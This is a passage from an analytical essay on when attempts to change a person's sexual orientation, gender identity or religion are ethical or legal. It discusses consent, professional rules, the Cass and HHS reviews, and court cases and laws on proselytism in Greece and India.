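The objection is much stronger when particular people apply the pressure. Suppose Joel, who is 20, lives with his parents, and his father tells him to see a therapist or move out. For an article on Longreads, a writer interviewed 20 people from the New York area whose Hasidic communities had sent them to the same five or six psychiatrists. They said the psychiatrists had prescribed antipsychotics, hormones or antidepressants for things like questioning their faith or fantasising about same-sex partners. A patient who is sent to treatment this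 way may sign a consent form without having had much choice.

Joel's case could justify legal action against his father, and against a therapist who knew about the threat. Aaron's case calls only for precautions. His therapist could see him alone and ask who is paying and what would happen if he stopped. Cruz proposed that therapists should also have to treat a client's unhappiness for a significant period before trying to change his orientation. If Aaron is mainly lonely, he may then stop wanting to change. If he still wants to, his therapist has better evidence that he means it.

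In *‘Conversion Therapy’ As Degrading Treatment*, Trispiotis and Purshouse (2021) argue that all conversion therapy is degrading treatment, even if it involves only conversation. In their view, the client's consent is irrelevant because European human rights law prohibits degrading treatment absolutely. They accept that a religious therapist may believe gay men are as valuable as anyone else and want to save them from damnation. But they think such a therapist still gives a gay man's health and autonomy less weight than a heterosexual's.

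That is plausible for electric shocks. It is harder to apply to Aaron, because he himself ranks marriage and faith above sex with men. A state that overruled him would also give his autonomy little weight.

### False promises and professional refusal

If a therapist tells Aaron that most of her clients become straight, she is deceiving him, and he has not agreed to the treatment he will actually get. This is a reason to punish the deception, as the New Jersey jury did in the JONAH fraud case, and to require disclosure. The law could make therapists tell clients in writing what researchers have and have not established about change and harm, and describe the alternatives, including therapy that does not aim at change. If Aaron understands all this and still wants to go ahead, nobody is defrauding him.

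A clinician may still refuse to treat an adult who asks to change his orientation. In his 1974 presidential address to the Association for Advancement of Behavior Therapy, the psychologist Gerald Davison argued that therapists should stop trying to change people's orientation, even when patients asked them to. An outline of his argument from Harvard's school of public health (Harvard Chan, 2020) includes the heading "No Cure Without a Disease". That principle is too strict, because it would also rule out cosmetic surgery. A simpler reason for Davison's conclusion is that a patient's right to choose does not oblige a doctor to provide something that doesn't work.

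Professional bodies can also forbid their members to offer the therapy. According to Cruz, the main American associations of psychologists and psychiatrists both considered declaring it unethical in the 1990s but declined. Cruz thought doubts about consent might be serious enough to justify a professional rule but not a government ban. This seems right, because a therapist who breaks a professional rule may lose her standing in the profession but doesn't go to prison. A clinician's duties also give no reason to stop a pastor or a friend, who doesn't claim to provide medical treatment.

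### What Strizzi and Di Nucci said to Sullins

Jenna Strizzi and Ezio Di Nucci of the University of Copenhagen made several of these objections in reply to Sullins's 2022 paper, which suggested that change efforts might reduce suicide. They argued that any effect on suicide was irrelevant because the efforts violate people's rights and autonomy. They added that it is unethical to treat something that is not a disorder, and fraudulent to sell a treatment known not to work. In his 2023 response, Sullins said that people who want to change have rights too, and accused Strizzi and Di Nucci of censorship, which they denied.

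That last point is his strongest. If it is wrong to force Aaron to become straight because his sexuality is his own business, critics have to explain why they may stop him from trying. Strizzi and Di Nucci count beatings and rape among change efforts. These plainly violate people's rights, but we can infer little from this about conversations that Aaron has asked for. Sullins has a similar difficulty, because he says most such therapy is freely chosen but gives no figures.

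The strongest opposing argument is that a right to change one's orientation does not include a right to a treatment that fails to change it. Strizzi and Di Nucci say they support a right to change, but they doubt people can exercise it freely while prejudice is so common, and they think no existing method would let anyone exercise it at all. This is an excellent reason for a health service not to pay for the therapy, but a weaker reason to ban it, since adults may spend their own time and money on many things that probably won't work.

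### What if a drug worked?

In the 2014 paper *Brave New Love*, Brian Earp, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu imagined a safe and effective method of changing sexual orientation. No such method exists. *Born this way?* (Vierra and Earp, 2015) distinguishes it from drugs that lower sexual desire in general. The paper mentions reports from Israel that ultra-religious groups have given antidepressants to students at yeshivas, or religious colleges, for this side effect. Such a drug would reduce a student's desire for both men and women, while the imagined method would redirect his desire so that he could fall in love with his wife.

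The 2014 paper's main example was a yeshiva student whose attraction to men hindered spiritual goals he cared about more. Earp and colleagues opposed giving the drug to children or to anyone unwilling. But they thought that if an adult was suffering badly and could not or would not give up the beliefs that made him suffer, he should be free to take it, even if he had absorbed those beliefs from a homophobic community. Otherwise he would have to keep suffering for the sake of social progress that might come too late for him.

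If the drug worked, therapists could offer it without making false promises, and they could no longer refuse because it was useless. But the worry about consent would grow, because Joel's father would have more reason to insist on treatment if it worked.

The effect on other gay people could also be worse. Delmas (2014), in *Three Harms of “Conversion” Therapy*, argues that merely having the option would harm them. Take Ben, who is gay and happy about it. His mother has accepted him because she thinks he can't help it. Once the drug exists, she may press him to take it, and he will have to justify refusing. As other gay men take it, reasonably expecting an easier life as heterosexuals, those who refuse become a smaller group and face more hostility, which gives each of them a stronger reason to convert. Delmas concludes that nobody should create such a treatment.

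Vierra and Earp reply that gay rights should not depend on whether people can change. The law protects people from religious discrimination even though they can change their religion. Powell and Stein, in *Legal and Ethical Concerns about Sexual Orientation Change Efforts*, likewise reject innateness and lack of choice as the main basis for these rights. They are right about what society owes Ben, but their argument would not stop his mother from pressing him to change.

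Bradfield (2021) replies differently in *Sexual identity or religious freedom*, arguing that doctors who treat wounded soldiers are not endorsing war. But this analogy doesn't address part of Delmas's worry, which is that each treatment would help make the prejudice worse. Bradfield writes mainly about children too young to consent, and would allow a safe and effective treatment only in rare, urgent cases, and only from practitioners independent of any religious organisation.

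In *The ethics of sexual reorientation*, Aas and Delmas (2016) accept that a doctor who gave Aaron the drug would relieve his suffering but contribute to a practice that makes life harder for other gay people. Since doctors have to put their own patients first, Aas and Delmas think the medical profession would probably be obliged to provide the drug if it existed. They think researchers should avoid trying to develop it, because they have no such patients. This distinction seems right, since a doctor who refused Aaron an existing drug would be making him suffer for other people's prejudice.

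Existing therapies can also harm someone like Ben if his mother believes they work. Trispiotis and Purshouse add that the practice demeans all gay people, including those who never undergo it, by treating their identities as something to get rid of. Telling Aaron the truth cannot fully protect these people, who never agreed to the therapy, so harm to them is the best argument for banning even voluntary therapy. But Ben is more likely to suffer from an advertisement or a sermon than from a private session he never hears about, and researchers have not measured how much the sessions harm others. At present, a ban on advertising, or at least on false advertising, would address the problem more directly than a ban on helping Aaron.

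### What if the stigma were gone?

Delmas and Aas considered this question in a 2018 paper that Bradfield summarises. They would allow adults to use an effective treatment in a just society, where nobody thought less of gay people. Few people would need it, but it would give everyone more freedom. For instance, two heterosexual women who were close friends might both take it so that they could fall in love with each other. In an unjust society, Delmas and Aas think orientation should stay outside anyone's control, even though many individuals would benefit from changing it.

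Without stigma, Joel's father would have no reason to threaten him, and nobody would press Ben to convert, so the objections about consent and about harm to others would mostly disappear. The objection to false promises would remain, because a therapist who charged the two women for sessions that did nothing would still be cheating them. A colleague could also still refuse to offer the sessions.

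Real societies fall in between. In a city where the law, employers and most families treated gay people as equals, some Orthodox Jews and conservative Christians would still believe that God forbids gay sex. In such a city, Aaron could leave his community without losing his job or his safety. If he stayed and asked for the drug anyway, his choice would be freer than it is now, and it would put less pressure on Ben.

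### How the law treats an adult's consent

Canada's criminal law against conversion therapy makes no exception for consenting adults. An earlier bill, which lapsed when Parliament dissolved in 2021, would have made it a crime to put adults through the therapy against their will or to charge for it, but someone could still have provided it free to a willing adult. The act that passed later that year bans that too. Parliament justified the act partly by harm to people other than the client, writing in the preamble that conversion therapy harms society by spreading myths about sexual orientation.

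American states have mostly not restricted conversion therapy for adults. New York City tried to ban paid conversion therapy at any age, and an Orthodox psychotherapist sued. His lawyers said clients often came to him because they wanted to marry and live by their faith. The city repealed the law in 2019 and had to pay more than $100,000 in damages and legal fees, according to Universal Life Church Monastery. Since *Chiles v. Salazar*, a city would find it even harder to defend a ban on conversations with willing adults, because it could not argue that the ban protects children.

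The draft bill for England and Wales does not address consent, but an adult's agreement could still matter, because prosecutors would have to prove abuse. If Aaron had asked for the sessions and could stop whenever he liked, a jury would probably be reluctant to call them abusive. Joel's agreement would count for much less, because he gave it under threat.

Northern Ireland's bill, which was at committee stage in October, is stricter. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Conversion Practices (Criminalisation) Bill* (2026) explains that consent would not be a defence to any of its three offences, and that the Scottish government has consulted on the same approach. Psychological harm, including distress, would count. Suppose Aaron asks a religious life coach to help him change, and after a year he is distressed that nothing has changed. The coach could face up to two years in prison unless the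 bill's defence of reasonableness applied. A jury might consider Aaron's request when deciding what was reasonable, but the request alone would not protect the coach.

Germany's 2020 law takes a middle way by banning conversion treatment for minors, and for adults only if their consent is defective, for example because someone deceived or threatened them. Under that law, Joel's therapist would be acting illegally, but Aaron's would not, provided she had told him the truth.

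## Where does exploring gender identity end and trying to change it begin?

Canada's ban and the draft bill for England and Wales also cover attempts to change gender identity, which are harder to distinguish from exploration than attempts to change sexual orientation. Being gay requires no medical treatment, but a transgender teenager may want hormones that permanently change the body, and a doctor has to ask some questions before prescribing them. Some therapists say they only ask questions, while their critics say that questions can be a way of talking a patient out of being transgender. Because the questions often sound the same in both cases, they reveal less than which results the therapist would accept and what she withholds until she gets one of them.

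### What the terms mean

Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. People are transgender if their gender identity differs from the sex recorded at their birth. Some of them have gender dysphoria, which is distress about that difference. A social transition means living in line with their gender identity, usually with a new name, pronouns and clothes. A medical transition changes the body with surgery, sex hormones or drugs that hold back puberty.

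In 2013, the American Psychiatric Association replaced the diagnosis of "gender identity disorder" with "gender dysphoria" to make clear that the problem was the distress and not the identity. *Transporting the Burden of Justification* (Ashley, 2022) notes that some of those involved wanted to keep a diagnosis so that patients could still get help to transition. By contrast, therapists relied on the diagnosis that replaced homosexuality in 1973 to continue trying to change people's sexual orientation.

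In affirming care, clinicians accept the identity that patients describe and help them live in it, with medical treatment if they want it and it seems suitable. Exploratory therapy is talking therapy that examines a person's feelings about gender, and its practitioners say they don't aim for a particular outcome. But *Exploring the gender care experiences and perspectives of individuals*, a Canadian study of people who had stopped or reversed a transition, describes it as "required, in-depth talk therapy over an extended period" and says its practitioners often see medical transition as a last resort.

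### The case for exploring first

In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020), D'Angelo, Syrulnik and colleagues argue that exploratory therapy should be the first treatment for every young person with gender dysphoria, partly because something else may be causing the distress. They describe a woman who comes to hate her female body after a sexual assault, and a boy who is bullied by classmates for liking fashion and decides he would fit in as a girl. A therapist who only supported the new identity would leave the trauma untreated. They also worry about teenagers who are ashamed of being attracted to their own sex, and ask whether affirming care sometimes amounts to conversion therapy for gay people.

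Gender identity can also change as children grow up. D'Angelo and colleagues cite studies in which 61% to 98% of children with early dysphoria no longer identified as transgender by adolescence or young adulthood. But many of these studies used older, broader diagnostic criteria, which a child could meet without claiming to be the other sex. Clinics now see many teenagers, mostly girls, whose dysphoria began recently, and D'Angelo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often it lasts in this group.

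Their other main reason is that some treatment is irreversible. Hormones can permanently deepen a voice, and some combinations of treatment are likely to cause infertility. D'Angelo and colleagues say that they and their peers see growing numbers of patients who regret transitioning and wish they had first had help understanding why they wanted to. Some had told their therapists about their doubts, but the therapists blamed internalised transphobia and encouraged them to carry on. Members of the Unification Church learned to explain away their doubts in much the same way.

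These are good reasons to be careful about giving a teenager hormones. They do not show that exploratory therapy relieves dysphoria, for which D'Angelo and colleagues can cite only a few small case studies. Waiting is also risky, because the teenager may meanwhile go through a puberty that is itself partly irreversible.

### Why critics distrust the questions

Ashley, a bioethicist and legal scholar, objects that some therapists look for a cause of a patient's gender identity only when the patient is transgender, and that the causes they look for, such as trauma, mental illness or the influence of friends, are reasons to disbelieve the patient. Ashley argues that requiring every transgender patient to undergo this search before getting medical care treats being transgender as suspect, and therefore considers the requirement unethical unless somebody can justify it, whether or not anyone calls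 it conversion therapy.

Ashley argues that if two treatments work equally well and one of them demeans patients, a clinician should choose the other. People who discourage transition would therefore need evidence that their approach has much better results than the alternatives, not just a lack of proof that it is harmful. Ashley finds no such evidence.

Ashley's objection is persuasive against a therapist who would prefer her patients not to be transgender. It is less persuasive against a doctor deciding whether to prescribe hormones, because a girl who is content as a girl is not asking for a treatment that could leave her infertile. Ashley points out that people take risks in sport and cosmetic surgery without anyone thinking them ill, but a careful surgeon would still ask a 15-year-old why she wanted a new nose, and would sometimes refuse. The objection has more force when a patient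 wants only a new name and a haircut, which need no prescription and are much easier to reverse.

A question can also suggest its own answer. *Transgender Children* warns that interpretations offered as exploration can push a patient towards a more conventional gender. A therapist who asks every week whether the patient's feelings about gender began when their father left has made her opinion clear, even if she never states it. Trans Safety Network (2024) goes further, arguing that gender-exploratory therapy cannot offer transgender patients real exploration, partly because the organisations behind it are hostile to them. That is too sweeping to be true of every therapist who uses the name, but some proponents do seem to have decided the answer in advance. Dianna Kenny, who co-wrote the paper by D'Angelo and colleagues, subtitled a later article, *Psychotherapy for Gender Dysphoric Young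 People*, "It Is Not About Gender".

### Turban's survey

In 2020, the psychiatrist Jack Turban and three colleagues published a much-cited study of the harm linked to attempts to change gender identity. They used the 2015 US Transgender Survey, which had 27,715 respondents. One question was whether any professional, such as a psychologist, counsellor or religious adviser, had tried to "make you identify only with your sex assigned at birth", or in other words to "stop you being trans".

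Turban and colleagues compared 3,869 people who said a professional had tried to change their gender identity with 15,882 who said none had. The first group had more than twice the odds of ever having attempted suicide, and 56% higher odds of severe recent distress. Among people who recalled a professional trying to change their gender identity before they were ten, the odds of ever having attempted suicide were about four times as high. McLean Hospital reported that these efforts were linked to poor mental health whether they came from secular therapists or religious advisers.

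The survey's organisers recruited people through transgender advocacy groups and excluded anyone who no longer identified as transgender. D'Angelo and colleagues compared the respondents with the transgender people in a government health survey that used random sampling. In Turban's data, 47% had finished college or technical school, versus 14% in the government survey. D'Angelo and colleagues also note that the two groups Turban compared did not differ significantly in suicide attempts over the previous year.

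Their most serious objection is that nobody knew what the respondents' mental health had been before they saw the professional. A therapist might decide to treat a patient's severe depression before discussing hormones, and the patient might remember this as an attempt to stop the transition. Blosnich and Sullins's dispute over sexual orientation had the same problem with the order of events. The result for young children is harder to explain this way, since few children attempt suicide before age ten. But parents who took a six-year-old to such a professional may have been hostile in other ways too.

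D'Angelo and colleagues also argue that the question could not distinguish coercion from a neutral assessment that the patient disliked. If they are right, the survey cannot show that exploratory therapy is harmful, but it also gives no reason to think the therapy is safe. They may overstate the confusion, though, because the question asked what the professional was trying to do, and a patient who had only answered open questions had no obvious reason to say yes.

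A newer survey also depends on what people remember and on how they understood what the professional was doing. HealthDay's *Recall of Conversion Practice Exposure Tied to Mental Health Symptoms* (2024) describes research by Nguyen Tran and colleagues, who used questionnaires that 6,601 people from sexual and gender minorities had completed for a study. People who recalled attempts to change both their orientation and their gender identity had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and more suicidality.

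### What the British and American reviews concluded

The paediatrician Hilary Cass (2024) led a four-year review of gender services for children, commissioned by NHS England. In her final report, she wrote that psychological treatment is meant to explore patients' concerns and relieve their distress, whether or not they go on to medical treatment, and not to change who they think they are. She thought that equating such treatment with conversion therapy might keep young people from getting support.

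The Cass Review does not undermine the case for banning conversion practices aimed at gender identity, although the campaign group Sex Matters concluded in its *Cass Review briefing* (2024) that it "totally undermines any case" for such a ban. Cass was describing therapy that does not try to change gender identity, which a well-drafted ban would not cover, and she also wrote that no LGBTQ+ group should be subjected to conversion practices.

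Cass recommended therapy, but the University of York researchers who reviewed the evidence for her found only ten studies of psychological support for these patients, most of low quality. Rhodes (2024) reported in *…young people caught in the middle of a stormy social discourse…* that the British Psychological Society welcomed her emphasis on psychological therapies and agreed that better evidence was needed. In *The Cass Review*, a critique of Cass's report, Horton (2024) complains that the British government cited the report to justify leaving transgender people out of a planned ban on conversion therapy.

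The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) produced the American review after President Trump ordered it to report on the evidence within 90 days. *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services Report on Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (Dawson, 2025) summarises the May 2025 version, whose authors HHS did not name. They judged the evidence for every kind of treatment to be poor, stressed the risks of medical transition, and recommended psychotherapy as an alternative. They called it misguided to equate exploratory therapy with conversion therapy, and partly blamed that label for a "dearth of research" (quoted in Healthcare Dive).

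They also wrote that systematic reviews had found "no evidence of adverse effects of psychotherapy in this context", according to The Washington Times. This is weak reassurance, because researchers have done so little work on the question that they could easily have missed harms.

According to Healthcare Dive, the department never fully defined exploratory therapy. A passage that Dawson quotes describes it partly as "trying to help children and adolescents come to terms with their bodies". Cass had said that therapy should help patients whether or not they transition. The American wording comes closer to naming a preferred result, because a teenager who became happy by taking hormones would not obviously count as a success.

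HHS (2025) published a final version in November and called it peer-reviewed. Good Morning America reported that some of the reviewers had already spoken against affirming care, and that the American Psychiatric Association, which also reviewed it, complained of a lack of transparency. HHS (2026) said in a supplement that the American Academy of Pediatrics and the Endocrine Society had refused invitations to take part in the review.

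Both sides see a role for psychotherapy, but they disagree mainly about whether it should help a teenager decide about medical treatment or replace that treatment. Some medical groups replied that psychotherapy already comes first in affirming care. WPATH, the international association that writes the most widely used guidelines for transgender health care, said that it does not regard psychotherapy as conversion therapy and that it supports a thorough assessment, according to What the Trans' *US Health Organizations Respond to HHS Report on Trans Youth Treatment*.

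### How laws and professional rules draw the line

Colorado's 2019 ban covered attempts to change a young client's "gender expressions", but it allowed support for "identity exploration and development" and help with transition. A counsellor was therefore safe if the exploration led towards transition, but could face a complaint if it led away from transition. The state's lawyers gave the U.S. Supreme Court a narrower reading of the ban than they had given the lower courts, and the justices replied that this reading would make much of the law's wording pointless.

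The draft bill for England and Wales covers attempts to change a person's gender identity in either direction. It exempts health care unless the care falls far below the expected standard. The Office for Equality and Opportunity's *Conversion Practices Draft Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) equate care that poor with gross negligence, and include private and unregulated practitioners in the exemption.

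This would not penalize a therapist for asking a clumsy question. It would also exempt one who deliberately spent a year trying to persuade a patient not to be transgender, unless a court decided that the treatment fell far below proper care. The court would presumably ask what the professions consider proper, and the professions disagree.

The main joint statement from leading British health bodies is a 2017 memorandum, which the NHS also signed. Trispiotis and Purshouse quote its definition, under which conversion therapy assumes that one gender identity is "inherently preferable to any other" and attempts to change or suppress someone's identity on that basis. The UK Council for Psychotherapy withdrew its support in April 2024 because of concerns about how the memorandum applied to children. During the dispute that followed, Cass said that "exploration of these issues is essential" (Attenborough,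 2024, *Psychotherapy body rows with trans activists over conversion therapy memo*).

Under the memorandum's definition, a doctor may advise against hormones because they could make a patient infertile, as long as the doctor does not think it worse to be transgender. Ashley's definition is wider and includes discouraging a desired gender presentation by delaying or preventing transition. *Conversion Practices in Eating Disorder Treatment* likewise treats delaying or denying transition care as a covert form of conversion practice. The narrower definition seems better, because a doctor can have concerns about a drug without doubting the patient's gender identity. But a therapist who does want to change a patient's identity can delay transition for that purpose, and will probably describe the delay as caution.

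### Three consultations

These rules depend heavily on intention, which nobody can observe directly. Evidence of it can come from the therapist's stated aim, whether she questions every outcome equally, whether the patient can stop, and whether the patient's other care depends on taking part.

Leo is 15. His birth certificate lists him as female, but he has lived as a boy for a year. He is depressed and wants testosterone. Imagine him seeing three different therapists.

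Dr Amin tells him that she has no preference about how he ends up living. She asks how he feels about his body and what the start of puberty was like, two questions that *Negotiating Gender in Everyday Life* recommends. She asks what he hopes testosterone would change and what he might regret, and asks the same about going without it. If he doesn't want to talk about gender one week, they talk about something else. She treats his depression whatever he decides, and doesn't hold up his referral to a gender clinic.

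This is exploration by all four tests. *LGBTQ+ Cultural Sensitivity Training for Mental Health Professionals in the USA* gives the similar example of a clinician who helps a confused 14-year-old without steering them, and does not count this help as conversion therapy. Whether Leo decides after six months that he is a girl after all or goes on to take testosterone, Dr Amin has neither converted him nor failed.

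Mr Barlow promises Leo's parents that he will give them their daughter back, but tells Leo that the two of them are only exploring. He asks about trauma, and when Leo says there wasn't any, he concludes that Leo has buried it. He never asks what has gone well since Leo began living as a boy. Leo's parents have taken his phone and will return it only if he attends, and Mr Barlow has advised them not to let him see anyone else about his depression. Mr Barlow fails every test, however gently he speaks. Under the English draft, though, a prosecutor would still have to prove abuse and serious harm and, if Mr Barlow counted as a health worker, would first have to overcome the health-care exemption.

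Dr Chen also says she has no preferred outcome, and she may believe it. But she will not refer Leo to a gender clinic until he has seen her every week for a year. She asks about his depression, bullying and whether he might be a lesbian, and much less about why being a boy might suit him. He can stop whenever he likes, but then he gets no referral. D'Angelo and colleagues would probably call this prudent, but Ashley would call it unethical.

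Her stated aim is acceptable, but her questions are one-sided and Leo has little real freedom to leave. The condition she places on the referral is the hardest part to judge. Somebody needs to find out whether Leo understands that he might become infertile, and whether he would still want testosterone if he were less depressed. This might take six sessions or forty, so a fixed year, regardless of what he says, is poorly suited to finding out.

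Dr Chen could settle much of the doubt by telling Leo at the start what she needs to know and referring him as soon as she knows it. If she cannot describe any answers that would satisfy her, she is waiting for him to change his mind. Her decisions about earlier patients would also be good evidence. If she has seen fifty teenagers like Leo and never thought any of them was ready, it is hard to believe she has no preference.

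In some places this test would reveal nothing about the therapist. By May 2025, according to Dawson, 27 American states had laws restricting medical transition for minors, so a therapist there may have no treatment to withhold. Leo would then have to judge her by her questions and by how she reacted if he was still a boy at the end of the year.

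## When is it acceptable to try to convert someone to another religion?

Proselytism is trying to persuade someone to adopt another religion. Most missionaries say openly what they want, whereas a therapist who wants Leo to stop living as a boy may hide that goal from him. But proselytism also aims to change some of a person's deepest commitments, and the missionary usually believes that the convert will be better off, perhaps for eternity. International law protects it, and most democracies allow it. If they are right to do so, wanting to change someone's deepest commitments for their own good can't be enough to make a practice wrong. Most of the disputes are about which methods are acceptable and whether the state should judge them.

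### The freedom to believe and the freedom to persuade

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. By 2024, 174 countries had ratified the covenant, according to BYU's *ICCPR Article 18*. The article covers an inner freedom to hold or change a belief and an outward freedom to express it in worship, teaching and practice. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, explained in *General Comment No. 22* (1993) that states may never restrict the inner freedom. They may restrict the outward one by law, but only when necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights.

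Trying to make people convert or recant by threatening them with violence or prison, or by denying them schooling, medical care or work, violates their inner freedom of belief. The camp in Xinjiang where Omir Bekali had to disavow Islam is a clear example, though China has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

In a 2012 United Nations report, Heiner Bielefeldt, the special rapporteur on religious freedom, wrote that people have a right to try to convert others as long as they don't coerce them. Anyone who wants to restrict this right must show with clear evidence that the restriction is necessary. The right also benefits the listener, because people can hardly choose a religion if nobody is allowed to make the case for it.

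### A visit to a cantor's wife

Greek police arrested Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness from Crete, more than sixty times for proselytism. One of these arrests came in March 1986, after he and his wife visited Georgia Kyriakaki, whose husband was the cantor at a local Orthodox church. They talked to her for ten or fifteen minutes about pacifism and the Bible, until her husband called the police. She later testified that she would not have let them in if they had said they were Jehovah's Witnesses, and that the conversation had not influenced her beliefs.

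A Greek law from the dictatorship of the 1930s made it a crime to try to undermine someone's religious beliefs through inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of their "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". An appeal court gave Kokkinakis three months in prison, which it converted to a fine. It reasoned that he had analysed the Bible so skilfully that Kyriakaki could not challenge him.

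In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by six votes to three that Greece had violated Minos Kokkinakis's religious freedom by convicting him of proselytism. The Court distinguished bearing witness to one's faith from "improper proselytism", which could include offering material or social advantages to gain members, putting improper pressure on people in distress, or even using violence or brainwashing. The Greek courts had repeated the words of the law without explaining how Kokkinakis had acted improperly. But the Court left the law in force and declined to define "improper" in general terms.

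The judges disagreed about whether a state should distinguish proper from improper attempts at conversion. Judge Valticos, who dissented, thought that systematically trying to change people's religion was an attack on their beliefs and that religious freedom did not protect it. Judge Martens argued that a state that must be neutral between religions has no standard for making that distinction, though it can still prosecute a missionary who assaults someone.

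Judge Pettiti objected to letting the state decide that an adult is too weak-minded for a conversation. The Greek judgment supports his objection, because the court treated a good argument as exploitation and Kyriakaki's failure to answer it as evidence of her weakness. By that reasoning, any missionary who argued well would risk conviction.

According to figures that Kokkinakis supplied and the government did not dispute, Greek police arrested 4,400 Jehovah's Witnesses between 1975 and 1992, but courts convicted only 208.

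### The same officers and two kinds of listener

Three Pentecostal officers in the Greek air force tried to convert airmen in their unit. One of them raised religion with an airman called Kokkalis about thirty times and another about fifty times, at first without revealing that they were not Orthodox. Kokkalis said they were always polite but that the conversations bothered him. Another airman, Antoniadis, said he had felt obliged to join in because the officers outranked him.

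Two of the officers also approached civilians. Anastassia Zounara's marriage was breaking down after her husband joined their church. They urged her to convert too and told her that the devil possessed her and her children. One of the two officers also preached to a family and their neighbours after calming a relative who had been raving.

In *Larissis and Others v. Greece* (1998), the Court accepted the officers' convictions for approaching the airmen but not those for approaching the civilians. It found no evidence that the officers had threatened the airmen or offered them anything, and acknowledged that they might not have applied pressure consciously. But an airman cannot easily walk away from a conversation that a superior has started, whereas a civilian could have treated the same remarks as an ordinary exchange of ideas.

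Power can therefore make persuasion improper even when the person who holds it means well. A friendly manager who keeps inviting her staff to a prayer meeting may not realise that they are worried about how refusing would affect their next pay review. The Court added that people of different ranks may still discuss religion. It took into account that the officers had persisted and that the airmen had felt unable to refuse.

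The Court was less convincing about a third airman, Nikolaos Kafkas, who did convert. He testified that he had started the discussions by asking one of the officers why he was so peaceful, that nobody had pressed him, and that he had first visited the church after leaving the air force. His father said the officers had used their rank. The Court deferred to the Greek judges, who had seen Kafkas give evidence, and concluded he must have felt some constraint. Deprogrammers had been similarly unwilling to believe converts who said they had chosen their religion.

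Zounara's case is difficult for the opposite reason. What the officers told her was more frightening than anything they are known to have told the airmen, and she developed psychological problems. The Court pointed out that she had first sought the officers out and had eventually broken with the church. But people can escape improper pressure, so her leaving doesn't show there was none. The better argument for the Court's decision is that the officers had no authority over her, and that a law against frightening unhappy adults with talk of the devil would cover much ordinary preaching.

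### India's anti-conversion laws

India's constitution guarantees the right to "profess, practise and propagate" religion. But in 1967 Odisha became the first state since independence to pass an anti-conversion law, and Madhya Pradesh followed in 1968 (Suryawanshi 2026, *Maharashtra's anti-conversion law*). Both laws banned conversion by force, fraud, or inducement, which Madhya Pradesh called "allurement".

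In 1977 the Indian Supreme Court upheld both laws in *Stainislaus v. State of Madhya Pradesh*, a case brought by a Catholic priest. It held that the right to propagate a religion covers explaining its teachings but not converting anyone. The Court reasoned that deliberately trying to convert someone interferes with that person's freedom of conscience, and Valticos later reasoned in much the same way. But a woman who listens to a preacher, thinks it over and changes her mind has used her freedom of conscience. The Court also relied on the states' power to keep public order. That is a better reason for stopping forced conversions, though if a crowd attacks people for converting freely, the police should protect the converts.

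Newer laws go much further. Under a 2021 law in Uttar Pradesh, people who want to convert must notify a magistrate 60 days beforehand, and the police look into their reasons. The law's definition of allurement includes the promise of a better lifestyle and "divine displeasure", so it might cover a sermon about hell. According to *Congress dilemma over Karnataka's anti-conversion Act* (Hirehalli, 2026), Karnataka's 2022 law counts gifts, jobs and free education as allurement. People other than the convert may complain, and the accused must prove that the conversion was lawful. The usual sentence is three to five years, rising to ten if the convert is a woman, a minor or a member of an officially recognised disadvantaged caste or tribe.

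In India, Rajasthan passed a law restricting religious conversion in 2025, with sentences of up to life imprisonment, and Maharashtra and Chhattisgarh passed theirs in 2026. Nepal makes it a crime to convert another person, and since 2015 Myanmar has required people who want to change religion to apply to a local board.

The governments that passed these laws say they are protecting people who can't easily protect themselves. A landless labourer may depend on a mission for his children's school and his wife's medicine, and he may be afraid to complain about the people who run it. Such pressure leaves little evidence, which is a reason for an official to speak to him before he converts. Some of the alleged offences are also serious. In the first reported case under Maharashtra's law, police accused a 22-year-old man of pressing his partner, a minor, to convert to his religion. In July 2026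 a court in Uttar Pradesh sentenced an occultist to ten years in prison, according to The Siasat Daily's *Court convicts Shakir Hussain in forced religious conversion case* (2026).

It is much less clear that forced conversion is common. A Maharashtra minister said his department had received more than 100,000 complaints about "love jihad", the alleged practice of Muslim men courting Hindu women to convert them. The department's committee reportedly had no complaints of forced conversion when someone made a freedom of information request. Police in Uttar Pradesh registered 427 cases and arrested 833 people between January 2021 and April 2023. But arrests are poor evidence of coercion under a law that lets the police treat a free school place as allurement.

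Christians and Muslims object that the laws encourage harassment and bring charities under suspicion for helping the poor. The notice rules also seem to conflict with Article 18, which India has accepted, because the UN Human Rights Committee says that nobody may be compelled to reveal their religion. A Hindu woman who wants to become a Christian may have good reason to keep this from her family and local officials. The laws also don't treat all religions alike. Uttar Pradesh exempts people who return to their previous religion, and Rajasthan exempts people who return to an ancestral one. In practice, these exemptions mostly help Hindu groups that campaign to bring converts back. If poor villagers need protection from people who offer them food to convert, they need it whether those people are Christian missionaries or Hindu activists.

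These objections have had some success in individual cases. In October 2025 the Supreme Court threw out several prosecutions under the Uttar Pradesh law and said criminal law must not be used to harass innocent people. In July 2026 it halted the prosecution of a man in Madhya Pradesh who was accused of forcing a family to convert to Islam, although he was said to be a Hindu himself (Jain, *MP Freedom Of Religion Act*, 2026). In October 2026 the Bombay High Court said people accused of insulting a couple's religion had only been promoting their own, according to Hindustan Times' *Insisting on conversion not insult to religious beliefs* (2026).

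The Supreme Court has not decided whether the newer laws are constitutional. D'Souza (2026), in *6 years*, complains that a challenge has waited six years while such laws have spread to 13 states and led to thousands of arrests. On 26 October 2026 the Court asked for a response to a petition against Chhattisgarh's law, and it will hear that petition with the challenges to the Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan laws (Hindustan Times, *Supreme Court issues notice on plea against Chhattisgarh anti-conservation law*, 2026). Karnataka's cabinet decided in June 2023 to repeal the state's law, but the legislature had not passed a repeal bill by late November 2026.

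### Aid, children and hidden affiliations

The Canadian philosopher Elmer Thiessen argued in *The Ethics of Evangelism* (2011) that proselytism is not wrong in itself, and he proposed tests for doing it ethically. Under his tests, missionaries should not coerce people physically, psychologically or through social position, or win converts with material inducements. They should tell the truth and allow other religions the freedom they claim for their own. Several of these tests are matters of degree, so they are more useful to missionaries examining their own conduct than to prosecutors. Bielefeldt similarly welcomed the codes of conduct that some religious groups have adopted, but insisted that states should not enforce them.

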